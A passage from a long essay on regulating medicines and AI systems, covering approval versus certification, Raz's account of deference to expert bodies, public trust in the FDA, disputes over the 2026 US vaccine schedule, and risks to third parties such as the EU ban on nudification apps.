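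Flanigan has two answers. The first is that she isn't asking anyone to supply Danny with insulin, only asking officials not to stop a willing seller from selling it to him. In 2012, though, she did make a demand on other people, when she called for pharmacists to have a legal duty to give everyone access to whatever they stock. Her second answer is to the objection that a drug ban restricts companies and leaves patients free. She points out that a law against performing abortions would restrict the right to end a pregnancy even if no pregnant woman ever faced a penalty. The comparison counts against the view that bans on sellers never restrict buyers. But it applies only to things people have a right to, and whether they have a right to drugs is the question in dispute.

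She could press Quong harder by pointing out that informed consent covers more than touching. A doctor who lies about a cancer diagnosis violates it without touching the patient, which suggests that the doctrine protects the patient's decision as well as her body. Quong could reply that doctors owe patients the truth only so that their permission to be touched is genuine, but that fits badly with the fact that patients who can't be treated still have a right to know their diagnosis.

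Other critics doubt that autonomy can support so much of Flanigan's case. *The value of autonomy and the right to self-medication* (2012), by James Stacey Taylor, argues that autonomy is the weakest ground for informed consent and depends on the two reasons about well-being. If so, her case depends on whether free access would make people better off. Adrienne Martin agrees with Flanigan that the value of autonomy is best understood through Kant, but is more willing to forbid self-destructive acts. In *Prescription requirements* (2012), Flanigan answers that some Kantians want to promote people's capacity to choose, while others, including her, want to respect the choices people make. Eyal had already objected that she assumes this reading of autonomy without arguing for it. Taylor reports that the critics in the 2022 issue led Flanigan to rethink how much bodily rights protect.

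The difference between forcing a drug on a patient and withholding one seems real, but it is a difference of degree. Forcing needs a far stronger justification, so the FDA's approval requirement is compatible with informed consent. Withholding still needs some justification, and the usual one, that the drug might harm the patient, is weakest for people with little left to lose. In the Cato Unbound debate, Christina Sandefur of the Goldwater Institute, which campaigns for wider access to experimental drugs, describes two brothers with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. Max entered a trial of a promising treatment and improved. His older brother Austin was too ill to qualify and got steadily worse. Nobody knows whether the drug would have helped Austin, and the FDA does let a few patients use drugs still in trials. But the chance that the drug was unsafe was a weak reason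 to keep it from a boy in his condition.

### Would certification protect people?

Even if patients have no right to unapproved drugs, certification might be the better policy. Under certification, a reviewer publishes its judgment of a drug, and people remain free to use drugs it has not endorsed. Klugman objects that people can't judge drugs for themselves, any more than they can test their tap water for lead. Judging a new drug requires testing it on thousands of patients, and companies that already complain about the cost of trials would do less testing if it were optional. Advertising would take the place of the missing evidence, and it influences even doctors.

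In Cato Unbound's *Autonomy's Past and Future* (2017), Flanigan replies that if patients are too ignorant to choose a drug, they are also too ignorant to refuse one, and nobody wants to give up informed consent. She argues that companies would still have a reason to get their drugs tested and certified, because insurers could decline to pay for uncertified ones. She also says it would have been wrong to force or trick Steve Jobs into surgery for pancreatic cancer, even to save his life, when he put it off for nine months against medical advice.

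The reply about ignorance is only half convincing. Debbie and Danny may be equally clever, but a patient who refuses treatment has usually just heard a doctor explain the disease and the options. Someone choosing among untested compounds needs facts that nobody has yet collected, and competence can't make up for that. The point about insurers is stronger, at least for expensive drugs, but it has little force for cheap pills that people buy with their own money.

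Bateman-House can't imagine a reputable firm selling drugs to patients where there is no regulator, because multinational drug companies stay out of the few countries that lack one. If she is right, ending premarket approval would mostly bring in products from less reputable firms. In Cato Unbound's *Autonomy without Warrant; Information without Guidance* (2017), Klugman adds that Flanigan ranks autonomy above the other principles of medical ethics without giving a reason. That is unfair to Flanigan's 2012 essay, which gives several, though a critic can reject them.

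Roberts (2020), in *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate*, supports Flanigan's position but finds problems with her proposal. In a variation on Mill's bridge example, a walker called Clive is about to cross a dangerous bridge. The World Bridge Certification Board has listed the bridge on its website and run an awareness campaign, but Clive has heard of neither. Flanigan would let a bystander stop Clive, because his ignorance makes him temporarily incompetent to cross. By the same reasoning, the mere existence of a certificate is not enough to make drug buyers competent. Roberts also notes that Flanigan's ban on deceiving customers would let a company withhold what it knows about risks if it openly announced that it was doing so, because on her account it would deceive nobody.

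Roberts's remedy is to put drugs behind the counter and give pharmacists the disclosure duties that doctors have now. Bateman-House asks how a compulsory talk with a pharmacist would be any less of a burden than a prescription. It might not be much quicker, but a competent adult would make the final decision, because the pharmacist would have to hand over the drug after explaining the risks.

### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

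A reviewer can let a harmful product through or keep a good one out, and the victims of the first error are easier to see. When an approved drug kills people, their families and the newspapers know whom to blame, but when a good drug is delayed, Flanigan points out, the patients who needed it appear to have died of their disease. A reviewer who wants to avoid scandal will therefore tend to block too much.

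Suppose companies want to sell 100 products, of which 20 are harmful. A reviewer blocks 18 of the harmful ones, but also 8 of the 80 good ones. Suppose also that a good product used by everybody would benefit the public by 2 units, and a harmful one used by everybody would harm it by 10.

Under premarket approval, the public gets 72 good products and 2 harmful ones, for a total of 72 × 2 − 2 × 10 = 124. Under certification, the reviewer reaches the same verdicts, but a quarter of people use the blocked products anyway. They gain 8 × 2 × ¼ = 4 from the good ones and lose 18 × 10 × ¼ = 45 from the harmful ones, so the total falls to 83. If a harmful product does only 0.5 in harm, the total is 144 − 1 = 143 under approval and 143 + 4 − 2.25 = 144.75 under certification.

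| | Harmful product costs 10 | Harmful product costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | 124 | 143 |
| Certification | 83 | 144.75 |
| No review at all | −40 | 150 |

Certification does better than approval if the products that approval would block do more good than harm overall. The share of people who ignore the certificate affects only the size of the difference. The good products among those blocked are worth 16 in total, and the harmful ones together do 18 times the harm each one does, so certification does better once that harm is less than about 0.89. When the harm is as small as 0.5, reviewing nothing does better still, which is roughly why novels don't need a licence.

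This assumes that people who ignore the reviewer choose blindly, but a patient who has studied her own rare disease may spot a good drug that the reviewer missed. Even so, with harms at 10, people would have to be more than eleven times as likely to use a good blocked product as a harmful one for certification to match a ban. Patients like Austin are a better argument for certification. Their disease will kill them anyway, so a bad drug would do them much less harm than it would do the public. A rule could allow them to use uncertified drugs while banning those drugs for everyone else.

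The figures also hold only if the reviewer sees the same evidence under both systems, and Klugman denies that it would. If companies tested less and the reviewer caught only 12 of the 20 harmful products, certification would yield 38 rather than 83. The outcome therefore depends about as much on whether companies keep testing as on whether people heed the results.

Delay is a milder form of blocking. If each product sells for ten years and review takes up one of those years, approval loses a tenth of its total, about 12 points here. Researchers have studied whether actual delays do that much harm since the 1970s. In 1973 Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law requiring proof of efficacy had cut the flow of new American drugs by more than half, and the physician William Wardell found that new medicines tended to reach British patients first. Critics pointed out that new drugs had become scarcer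 elsewhere too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that drug research had become less productive in Britain as well, though the fall was steeper in the United States.

The FDA has reviewed drugs faster since 1992, when drug companies began paying fees to fund quicker reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the earlier access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. That year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems afterwards, although FDA staff disputed their data. Both findings could be true, since faster review can let through more unsafe drugs and still do more good than harm.

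Sandefur's claim that the FDA's process takes fourteen years and costs $1.4 billion per drug is much less useful. Figures that large must include laboratory work and clinical trials as well as the agency's own review, and a careful company would do much of that work under certification too.

Flanigan even argues that officials who enforce premarket approval kill patients. Anomaly, in *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, a review of her book, replies that in this sense building codes and traffic laws also kill people, because any set of rules leaves some people dead who would have lived under another. Comparing total deaths under each set of rules is sensible, as in the example above. But the totals can't settle whether it is fair to make Austin bear the burden of protecting other patients, so a reply to Flanigan must also address fairness.

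### What carries over to AI

The division of work between reviewers and individuals carries over well to AI systems. A reviewer can keep a companion app that encourages suicide off the market, and a person can still decide she doesn't want a program for a friend. But Quong's argument implies that bodily integrity gives her no claim to an app the reviewer has blocked. Whether a ban is justified has to depend on how bad the harms are and how many users know what they are choosing.

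Certification carries over to AI less well, because the problem Clive raises is worse online. People who accept terms of service that demand their first-born child will not look up a certificate. No insurer pays for companion apps, so insurers cannot apply the pressure that Flanigan relies on. Hospitals are better placed to apply it, since they buy AI systems in bulk and can refuse uncertified ones.

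Drugs also stay the same after approval. A pill sold today contains the same molecule that the FDA reviewed, but a company can replace the model behind an app overnight and keep the name. If every change needed a new review, delay would be a much bigger problem than it is for drugs. A one-year review uses up a tenth of the useful life of a product that sells for ten years, but all the useful life of a model that its maker replaces within a year. A reviewer could instead approve a range of permitted changes, provided that somebody checked that the company stayed within it.

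Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions, and a trained doctor decides whether to prescribe it for others. No professional makes that decision when someone asks a general chatbot about homework or chest pain. The same product may belong among the 80 good ones for homework and the 20 harmful ones for chest pain, and a reviewer who must pass or block the whole product will then either allow a harmful use or block a good one. Approving or forbidding particular uses, such as offering the chatbot as a therapist, would be more accurate, but users can ignore those limits as easily as they ignore terms of service.

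Trials of AI companions are also harder to define than drug trials. A drug trial might compare a pill with a placebo for one disease and count deaths after a year. There is no placebo for a companion, because people know whether they are talking to one, and it isn't obvious whether a trial should measure loneliness after a month, friendships after five years or something else. Narrow tools are easier to test. For example, a hospital can test a sepsis alert much as it would test a drug.

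Where approval is impractical, the proposed reform of food ingredient rules suggests a less demanding first step. An AI company that tests its own model and keeps the results private is like a food maker with a GRAS panel. If the company had to give a regulator its conclusion and the evidence for it, the regulator would know that the product existed and what the company had found, though this would not stop a bad product from going on sale.

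## When deferring to an expert body is justified

A regulator that has seen an AI company's test results may know more about the product than any of its users, but that alone doesn't show that users should let the regulator decide for them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of when they should. He called it the service conception because, on his view, an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people under it.

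### Raz's conditions

The main condition is the normal justification thesis, which says that a body has authority over someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by treating its directives as binding than by judging for herself. Suppose a woman wants an AI agent to answer her email without leaking or deleting any of it. A testing laboratory spends weeks attacking such agents and publishes a list of the ones nobody should connect to a mailbox. She will probably protect her email better by obeying the list than by reading customer reviews, so the laboratory meets the condition.

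The thesis applies to one person and one subject at a time. A security engineer whose job is to attack agents may do better without the list. The laboratory's skill at finding leaks gives it no authority over whether the woman should let a program write her condolence letters. An organisation that sets one rule for everybody will therefore have more authority over some people than over others.

Raz adds that an authority should act mainly on reasons its subjects already have, which he calls the dependence thesis. *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) notes that an authority may also consider other things, such as its own administrative needs. For example, a hospital committee can weigh the price of note-taking software, since patients end up paying for it. But if the committee picks the software because the vendor is funding a new research wing, it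 is no longer serving the patients.

According to the pre-emption thesis, an authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons for and against an action, rather than being one more reason to weigh. Some arithmetic supports this, though it sounds servile. *Should one trust experts?* (Duijf 2021) models a layperson and an expert who judge independently. Suppose a woman is right about 60 per cent of email agents and a laboratory is right about 90 per cent. Out of 100 agents, they will disagree about 42, and she will be right about only 6 of those. If she trusts herself whenever they disagree, she will be right about only 60 of the 100 agents. Overruling the laboratory would help only if she were right in more than half of the cases where she did so.

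A directive replaces only the reasons that the authority was responsible for weighing. If a laboratory tests an AI agent for security and the agent passes, a user is still free to reject it because she dislikes its cheerful tone.

The independence condition requires that getting the right answer matter more than deciding for oneself. Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing by letting the board decide, but the condition might fail for a rule on something she wants to decide herself. Most people likewise don't care about making their own choices on email security. Choosing a companion is different because, on Raz's view, people partly create their own lives through the relationships and projects they choose. A laboratory that could predict which companion app would make the woman happiest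 would still have no authority to choose one for her.

Raz's theory is about directives, but institutions can vet a system without issuing any. A hospital that runs a sepsis alert, for example, doesn't order its patients to do anything. Raz's conditions still suggest asking whether patients do better when the hospital chooses the software, and whether they have reason to make that choice themselves. For the sepsis alert, the answer to the first question is probably yes and to the second probably no.

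### Knowing better and being in charge

If your neighbour is a financial adviser who knows that you would be better off selling your car, she still has no right to sell it for you. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Raz can explain part of this with the independence condition, since people often have reason to manage their own money. But suppose you don't care about choosing your own car insurance, and your neighbour reliably picks better policies than you do. You would be wise to follow her advice, but it seems odd to say you have a duty to. Raz allowed that his conditions are not always enough and that other moral considerations may matter.

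The conditions are more convincing as a test of when someone has good reason to defer. Such a reason makes delegation sensible, and a certifier needs nothing more because people remain free to ignore it. A regulator that bans a product or a hospital that doesn't ask for consent needs a further justification, which must come from its relationship to the public rather than its accuracy.

### Facts, recommendations and values

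Experts also ask for several kinds of deference at once, such as believing their claims and following their recommendations. In *Should I Do as I'm Told?*, Bennett (2020) imagines a doctor who says that resuscitation saves 20 per cent of people whose hearts stop outside hospital. If the doctor is competent and sincere, the patient has good reason to believe this. The doctor then recommends signing a form that tells staff not to attempt resuscitation. The doctor may have good reasons, such as having seen many families suffer through failed attempts. But a patient who believes in preserving life no matter what doesn't share those reasons, and so has no reason to sign. Bennett concludes that it is rational to follow a recommendation only if we have good reason to think the expert is recommending what is in our interest.

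Suppose a reviewer finds that regular users of a companion app spend four fewer hours a week with their friends than before. Users should believe this if the study was sound. But the recommendation "Don't use the app" also depends on the judgment that the lost hours matter more than whatever the app provides. A housebound man whose friends have died can accept the finding and sensibly ignore the advice.

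There is even less reason to defer to experts on pure questions of value. Worsnip points out in *Deference to Experts* that an epidemiologist who knows how COVID-19 spreads has no special knowledge of how to weigh the risk of infection against disruption to a child's education. Philosophers disagree about whether moral experts exist, and even if they do, the people who tested the software may not be among them.

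Some philosophers think that laypeople should set their own judgement aside entirely on factual questions and believe the experts. Jennifer Lackey objects that we would then have to believe an expert who said something obviously absurd. Worsnip finds this objection more convincing against a lone expert than against a broad consensus, which is seldom absurd and may be right even when it seems absurd. When experts disagree, Michael Huemer advises laypeople to suspend judgement, since they are unlikely to settle what the experts could not. That is good advice about what to believe, but someone deciding whether to give an AI agent access to her bank account still has to choose. The cautious choice is usually to wait, because she can connect the account later but may not be able to get stolen money back.

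Value judgements also affect how experts report facts. Suppose a laboratory calls an agent safe if it obeys a malicious instruction in at most one test in 1,000. That rate might be fine for planning holidays but much too high for paying bills. The laboratory can avoid making this judgement for everybody by publishing the measured rate along with the verdict.

### Defects and preferences

An example shows how much the division of work between reviewers and individuals matters. Suppose an AI system has a 20 per cent chance of a hidden defect that would harm each user by 5 units. Without the defect, it benefits each user it suits by 1 unit and harms each user it doesn't suit by 1 unit. Reviewers detect and block 90 per cent of defective systems, while individuals notice only 10 per cent. Individuals know whether the system suits them and use it only if it does. They also miss every defect that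 reviewers miss.

If the system suits 60 per cent of people and nobody reviews it, the average gain is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the average loss from defects is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.54, for a net loss of 0.06 per person. If reviewers check the system and then impose it on everyone, the average gain is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.16 and the average loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.10, for a net gain of 0.06. If reviewers check it and people then choose whether to use it, the net gain is 0.48 − 0.06 = 0.42.

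| Average result per person | System suits 60% | System suits 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Choice alone | −0.06 | −0.098 |
| Vetting, then imposed on all | 0.06 | 0.668 |
| Vetting, then choice | 0.42 | 0.686 |

Vetting followed by choice does best in both columns, but in the second, where the system suits 98 per cent of people, it is ahead by only 0.018. Asking people is then worthwhile only if the time and annoyance come to less than 0.018 per person, which is under a fiftieth of what the system gives a satisfied user. In general, the average benefit of asking is 0.9 times the share of people the system doesn't suit, because each of them avoids an average loss of 0.9 by saying no.

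The small benefit of asking for consent can easily disappear. Each person the system suits gains 0.7 on average from a vetted system, so asking would do more harm than good if more than about 2.6 per cent of them declined by mistake. A mistake here means an error such as confusing the system with another product, not a dislike of machines.

Asking people can also bring a much larger benefit than one might expect when a system suits 98 per cent of them. If the system harms each of the other 2 per cent by 20 units instead of 1, asking becomes worth about 0.32 per person. A blood transfusion suits nearly everybody, but doctors still ask because of what it would mean to a Jehovah's Witness. Reviewers therefore need to know how badly a system would affect the people it doesn't suit, as well as how many there are.

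The quality of the reviewers matters most when people have no choice. If reviewers caught only 75 per cent of defects and everyone had to use the system that suits 60 per cent of people, they would lose 0.09 each, which is worse than not reviewing the system at all. If people could choose after vetting, they would still gain 0.33 each.

### Knowing whether a reviewer deserves deference

In the example, reviewers catch 90 per cent of defects by stipulation, but people who rely on a real reviewer have to find out how good it is. Raz held that a body has authority only if its subjects can know that it meets his conditions, since otherwise their obedience is haphazard. They needn't have investigated, but a reasonable inquiry would have to show that the body meets the conditions, and more inquiry is reasonable when more is at stake.

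Placani doubts that people can often meet this requirement, for three reasons. First, the conditions may show only that it is sensible to act as if a body were legitimate, not that it is legitimate. Second, people may have no way to compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it themselves, and Raz admitted that in such cases it is undetermined whether they are subject to the authority. Third, Raz never fully explained what he meant by "right reason", so people with different values may disagree about whether an authority has brought them closer to it.

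The "as if" objection does little to undermine a certifier, because someone choosing an email agent can treat the laboratory's list as a working assumption, as people do with weather forecasts. It is a stronger objection to a body that claims a right to be obeyed. The other two objections are strongest where values differ. People agree that a leaked mailbox is a failure, so a laboratory can show that it prevents leaks. But they disagree about what makes a good companion, and a reviewer of companion apps could hardly prove that it chooses them better than users do.

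It is also unclear whether Raz thought people must believe that an authority is legitimate for it to have authority over them. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds passages that point each way. If belief is necessary, people who obey an authority still rely on their own judgement, because they judged that they should defer. But then a hospital's AI committee has no authority over most of its patients, who have never heard of it. If belief isn't necessary, the committee can have authority over these patients, but they aren't deferring in any ordinary sense, because someone else has decided for them. Telling patients that the committee exists and how it reaches its decisions would at least let them form a view of it.

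### Judging experts from the outside

Worsnip describes a dilemma about identifying experts. If an expert is anyone with official standing, experts are easy to find, but some of them are unreliable. People with a record of being right deserve deference, but checking that record takes knowledge that only another expert is likely to have. As a compromise, he suggests treating people with official standing as experts unless there are strong reasons to think them unreliable.

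Laypeople can look for reasons to trust an expert body without understanding the science. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things they can consider when experts disagree: the arguments on each side, how many other experts agree, what those who award credentials think, whether anyone has a conflict of interest, and each expert's track record. For a laboratory that reviews AI agents, conflicts of interest are probably the easiest to check. If companies pay the laboratory to test their agents, that should be public.

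Duijf shows why shared interests matter so much. Suppose again that the layperson is right 60 per cent of the time, and the expert 80 per cent. If their interests always coincide, she should defer. If they sometimes conflict, and the expert then recommends whatever suits the expert, she should defer only if their interests coincide at least two-thirds of the time. When interests conflict more often than not, a more skilled expert gives worse advice. If interests coincide only 40 per cent of the time, an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time gives good advice in 41 per cent of cases, while one who is right 60 per cent of the time does so in 48 per cent.

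A track record doesn't show whether an expert's bad advice comes from error or from conflicting interests. An honest expert who is right 60 per cent of the time gives a layperson good advice in 60 per cent of cases, and so does an expert who is never wrong but whose interests match hers only 60 per cent of the time. She shouldn't rely much on either, but the first needs better tools and the second needs different incentives. Track records in AI are also short, because a laboratory may have tested few systems, most of which companies have since replaced. They are biased as well, because they rarely include good systems that a reviewer blocked.

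A dispute in Ghana shows how little these methods can sometimes do. After Ebola broke out in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014, researchers planned two vaccine trials in the Ghanaian town of Hohoe, although Ghana had no cases. The Food and Drugs Authority approved the trials and vouched for their safety. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a group of eminent professors, objected that the country wasn't ready and worried about the inclusion of children. Newspapers accused the scientists of acting behind the public's back, and a rumour spread that the trials would bring Ebola into the country. Parliament suspended the trials. It let them go ahead five months later, but they had lost momentum and never took place.

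Goldman's list would not have helped a resident of Hohoe much. The arguments were technical, and both bodies had impressive credentials. Each spoke as an institution, so nobody could easily count how many scientists were on each side. A foreign drug company had an obvious interest in one of the trials, but that didn't show that the regulator was biased. Research misconduct elsewhere in Africa was a good reason to be wary of such trials in general, but it was weak evidence about these two. The regulator's legal duty to assess trials counted in its favour but didn't show that it assessed them well. Many people in the area had little schooling and got their news from the radio, so they couldn't have looked up much of this.

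It was reasonable for these residents to suspend judgement, which in practice meant not volunteering. Vaccine trials normally ask each volunteer for consent, so anyone who doubted the regulator could have protected themselves by declining. People cannot opt out of an AI system that runs on everybody, so disagreement among experts is a stronger reason not to impose one.

The regulator could also have made the residents' task easier. The health minister told Parliament that consultation had not been thorough enough. Reviewers can do much of the checking that laypeople can't do alone by announcing early, through the media people use, who they are, who pays them and which experts disagree. Journalists can then verify those disclosures.

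### Do people trust the FDA?

Americans seem to doubt the FDA's motives more than its expertise. *Trust in the Food and Drug Administration* (Feldman, Rand and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2022 survey in which 2,021 adults rated their confidence in the agency from 1 to 4. The average was 3.06 for its expertise in health, science and medicine, but 2.79 for acting in the public's best interest, 2.82 for following its own rules and 2.78 for being competent and effective. Its overall score of 2.87 was lower than the scores for doctors (3.09) and scientists (2.99) but higher than those for drug companies (2.57) and Congress (2.10).

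The gap between the ratings for expertise and motives is modest, about 0.3 points, and individual answers varied by much more. Still, it fits the accounts of Duijf and Bennett, on which people can believe that a body knows its subject and still have reason not to follow it. Hiring more scientists would do little to reassure such people. Self-described liberals also rated the agency higher on average (3.16) than self-described conservatives did (2.53).

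The respondents had signed up for an online panel, so they may not be typical. The survey took place before the changes in US health policy since 2025, and it doesn't show whether the doubts were justified.

### Does authority depend on being trusted?

Two papers in a 2025 issue of the journal *Diametros* disagree about whether an expert whom the public distrusts still has authority. Both discuss Britain's decision on COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children aged 12 to 15. In September 2021, the committee that advises the British government on vaccination declined to recommend them, because the benefit was small and the size of the possible harm uncertain. At the time, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was recommending them for the same age group. The British government authorised them a few days after the committee's decision, partly to prevent disruption to schooling.

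*Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy* (Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, 2023) argues that part of having expert authority on matters affecting the public is being trusted by the public. Experts should therefore be open about uncertainty, disagreement and the values behind their advice. The paper's example of this openness is the British committee's frank statement.

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, replies that experts have authority because they are in a better position to know, whether or not anyone believes them. Cassandra's prophecies were true although nobody trusted her. If trust created authority, it would be hard to say how many people had to trust someone to make them an authority, and creationists and biologists with equally large followings would be equally authoritative. In the vaccine case, Watson argues that laypeople should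 have suspended judgement about the medical evidence because the British and American experts disagreed about it. The government and its committee, however, were weighing different things, and both could have been right.

Watson has the stronger argument about facts, since a laboratory's finding that an agent leaks email is just as accurate if users distrust the laboratory. But Watson distinguishes authority about facts from political authority, and a reviewer who decides for other people needs both.

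Watson also doubts that transparency reliably produces trust. Bennett similarly argues that openness can show that experts are sincere without showing that their advice serves the listener. Openness is still worthwhile. If a reviewer explains how it weighed privacy against convenience, people who would have weighed them differently may lose confidence in it, and they are right to look elsewhere for advice.

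### When an institution hands a choice back

Institutions sometimes hand decisions they used to make back to individuals. Earlier in 2026, the CDC announced it would cut the number of immunizations it recommends for children from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. Some vaccines moved to "shared clinical decision-making", in which a family decides with a doctor, without a general recommendation to follow.

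A federal court issued a preliminary order against the change in March, in a case brought by the American Academy of Pediatrics and others, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The order also blocked Health Secretary Kennedy's appointees to the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. In August, President Trump signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and urged parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that a California judge has since allowed a group of states to pursue a separate challenge.

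A hearing on 6 October did not settle the administration's appeal against the March order. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the administration's lawyer argued the order keeps the committee from meeting, because courts might block any new members too. One of the judges said he couldn't tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

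Whether an agency should leave a choice to individuals depends on whether they can judge the question themselves. If a vaccine's benefits and risks for healthy children are nearly equal, and families reasonably weigh them differently, the agency should let families decide, though vaccines are a harder case than most because they also protect other people. The agency still has to determine how often the vaccine prevents serious illness or causes a side effect, because no parent can find that out. As in the earlier example, it can let people decide whether a product suits them, but it should keep looking for defects.

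If an agency moves to shared decision-making without new evidence, parents face a harder decision with no more information. Techdirt, a harsh critic of Kennedy, says the new schedule skipped the usual scientific review. CIDRAP's *'Chaos in communication'* describes the shift to shared decision-making as a source of confusion. Parents may also take "decide with your doctor" to mean the experts have found a problem, even if the only change is in who the experts are.

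Parents who used to follow the CDC's advice now have to reconsider whether it deserves their trust, while the American Academy of Pediatrics is fighting it in court. Users would face the same problem if a government body vetted AI systems and each new administration replaced its members. If the body published its evidence along with its verdicts, users could check whether a reversal came from new findings or only from new members.

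## Risks to people who were never asked

Parents who decline a measles vaccine for their child also create a risk for the baby next door, who is too young to have it. They can accept that risk for their own child but not for the baby. Many AI systems raise the same problem of third-party risk, in which one person's use of a system puts people at risk who did not choose it.

### What a user can't agree to

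The case for letting a reviewer deal with third-party risk runs as follows:

1. Consent permits only what the person giving it has a right to permit.
2. Users have no right to permit harm to other people.
3. So a user's agreement doesn't cover the risks that a system creates for others.
4. So a reviewer who restricts the system because of those risks overrides no valid consent.

Someone who gets into a car with a drunk driver may have accepted the danger to himself, but he can't accept it on behalf of pedestrians. A police officer who stops the car to protect them isn't overriding his consent.

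A reviewer who restricts an AI system to protect people other than its user isn't being paternalistic. A motorcyclist can call a helmet law paternalistic because it protects his own head, but he can't say the same about a law on brakes, which also protects other people. Many rules protect both the user and others, such as a rule that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poisonous gas. One way to test such a rule is to ignore the benefit to the user and ask whether the benefit to everyone else would still justify it.

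Step 4 concerns only the user's consent. The people at risk may have their own consent to give or refuse. If so, a reviewer who could have asked them but didn't has replaced their consent with the reviewer's own judgment. The argument also doesn't show who is entitled to be the reviewer.

Medical ethics already limits the consent requirement to protect third parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that substantial interventions require consent "absent severe jeopardy for third parties", but that the requirement stands even when other people would benefit from the intervention. A hospital may thus be justified in isolating a patient with a dangerous infection, but not in taking a kidney from an unwilling patient to save someone else. Likewise, a hospital that wants to record every consultation to train a better model for future patients can't appeal to third-party risk, because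 a patient who refuses endangers nobody.

### The harm principle and public health

Mill's classic harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), is that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. He did not count harm to people who had agreed to it freely and without deception.

Mill thought that only preventing harm to others could justify interference, but that it didn't always do so. Someone who wins a job harms the other applicants, but few people think the law should protect them from losing. Mill also discussed products that are both useful and dangerous, such as poison. He wrote that the state could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but people also buy it for innocent purposes. He suggested that sellers record each buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, which would hinder poisoners without much inconvenience to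 anyone else.

Public health law applies similar reasoning. A government doesn't ask each driver to agree to a speed limit, because a driver who refused would endanger others. Smoking bans in restaurants protect waiters as well as diners. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on Henning Jacobson, who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The court reasoned that liberty doesn't include a right to act regardless of the injury to others.

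Jacobson's case is a limited precedent for AI. The city fined him but did not vaccinate him by force, and the court warned that it might strike down health measures that were arbitrary or went beyond what safety required. A legislature had also authorised the vaccination requirement. A company that decides by itself how much risk its product may pose to the public can't claim the same authority.

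### The bystander, the person in the picture and the victim of an attack

Suppose a man agrees to let his doctor use AI note-taking software, and his daughter is with him. The software records her voice too, so the doctor should ask for her consent as well. Because asking takes only a few seconds, the hospital's approval of the software is no substitute for it.

The man then mentions that his son drinks heavily. The son isn't there, and if doctors had to ask absent relatives for consent, patients couldn't talk freely about their families. Doctors have always written such things down without the relatives' permission. The software adds an audio recording and an outside company, but the hospital can address both in its contract. The hospital should therefore protect the son, even though the daughter should decide for herself in the same consultation.

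"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. A man who uploads a picture of a colleague may have accepted the app's terms, but he cannot consent for her. Since 2 December 2026 an EU ban has applied to such systems and to those that generate child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text, which prohibits selling or using AI to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

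This ban enforces the woman's right to decide, and no regulator could decide for her that a picture was acceptable. Its wording also fits Mill's exception, since it lets an adult consent to such an image of herself.

An image generator usually can't tell whether the person in a photograph has agreed. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market. The simplest safeguard is to refuse all nudification requests, which seems worthwhile even though it will frustrate some consenting adults. Enforcement is a bigger worry. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still accessible a day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge a law, but anonymous operators abroad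 may have little fear of a fine.

Most customers of a general-purpose model that is good at finding software flaws might use it to fix their own programs, while a few use it to break into other people's. One of those attacks could shut down a hospital's computers and force it to cancel a patient's operation. Nobody could have asked for her consent in advance, because nobody knew who would be harmed.

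An invented example shows why customers' consent is no guide to whether an AI model should be sold when its risks also fall on other people. In a country of 100 million people, 10 million buy the model and gain 5 units each. One buyer in a million is an attacker, and each of the ten attacks does 8 million units of damage spread evenly over the population, for a total loss of 0.8 units per person. Every honest customer is still 4.2 units ahead, and refusing to buy wouldn't help her, since she would lose her 5 units and the attacks would happen anyway. But the 90 million people who didn't buy the model lose 0.8 units each, and the country as a whole is 30 million units worse off. The sale would be a mistake even if all 10 million customers read the terms carefully, agreed sincerely and were right about their own interests.

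A version of Mill's poison register could work better than selling freely or banning. Suppose the company checks the identity of customers who want the model's hacking skills. The trouble reduces each customer's benefit by 0.5 units, and the checks stop eight of the ten attacks. The country then gains 45 million units from the model and loses 16 million to attacks, for a net gain of 29 million. The nudification app is closer to a poison that people buy only for murder, so banning it is better.

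### How much risk is too much

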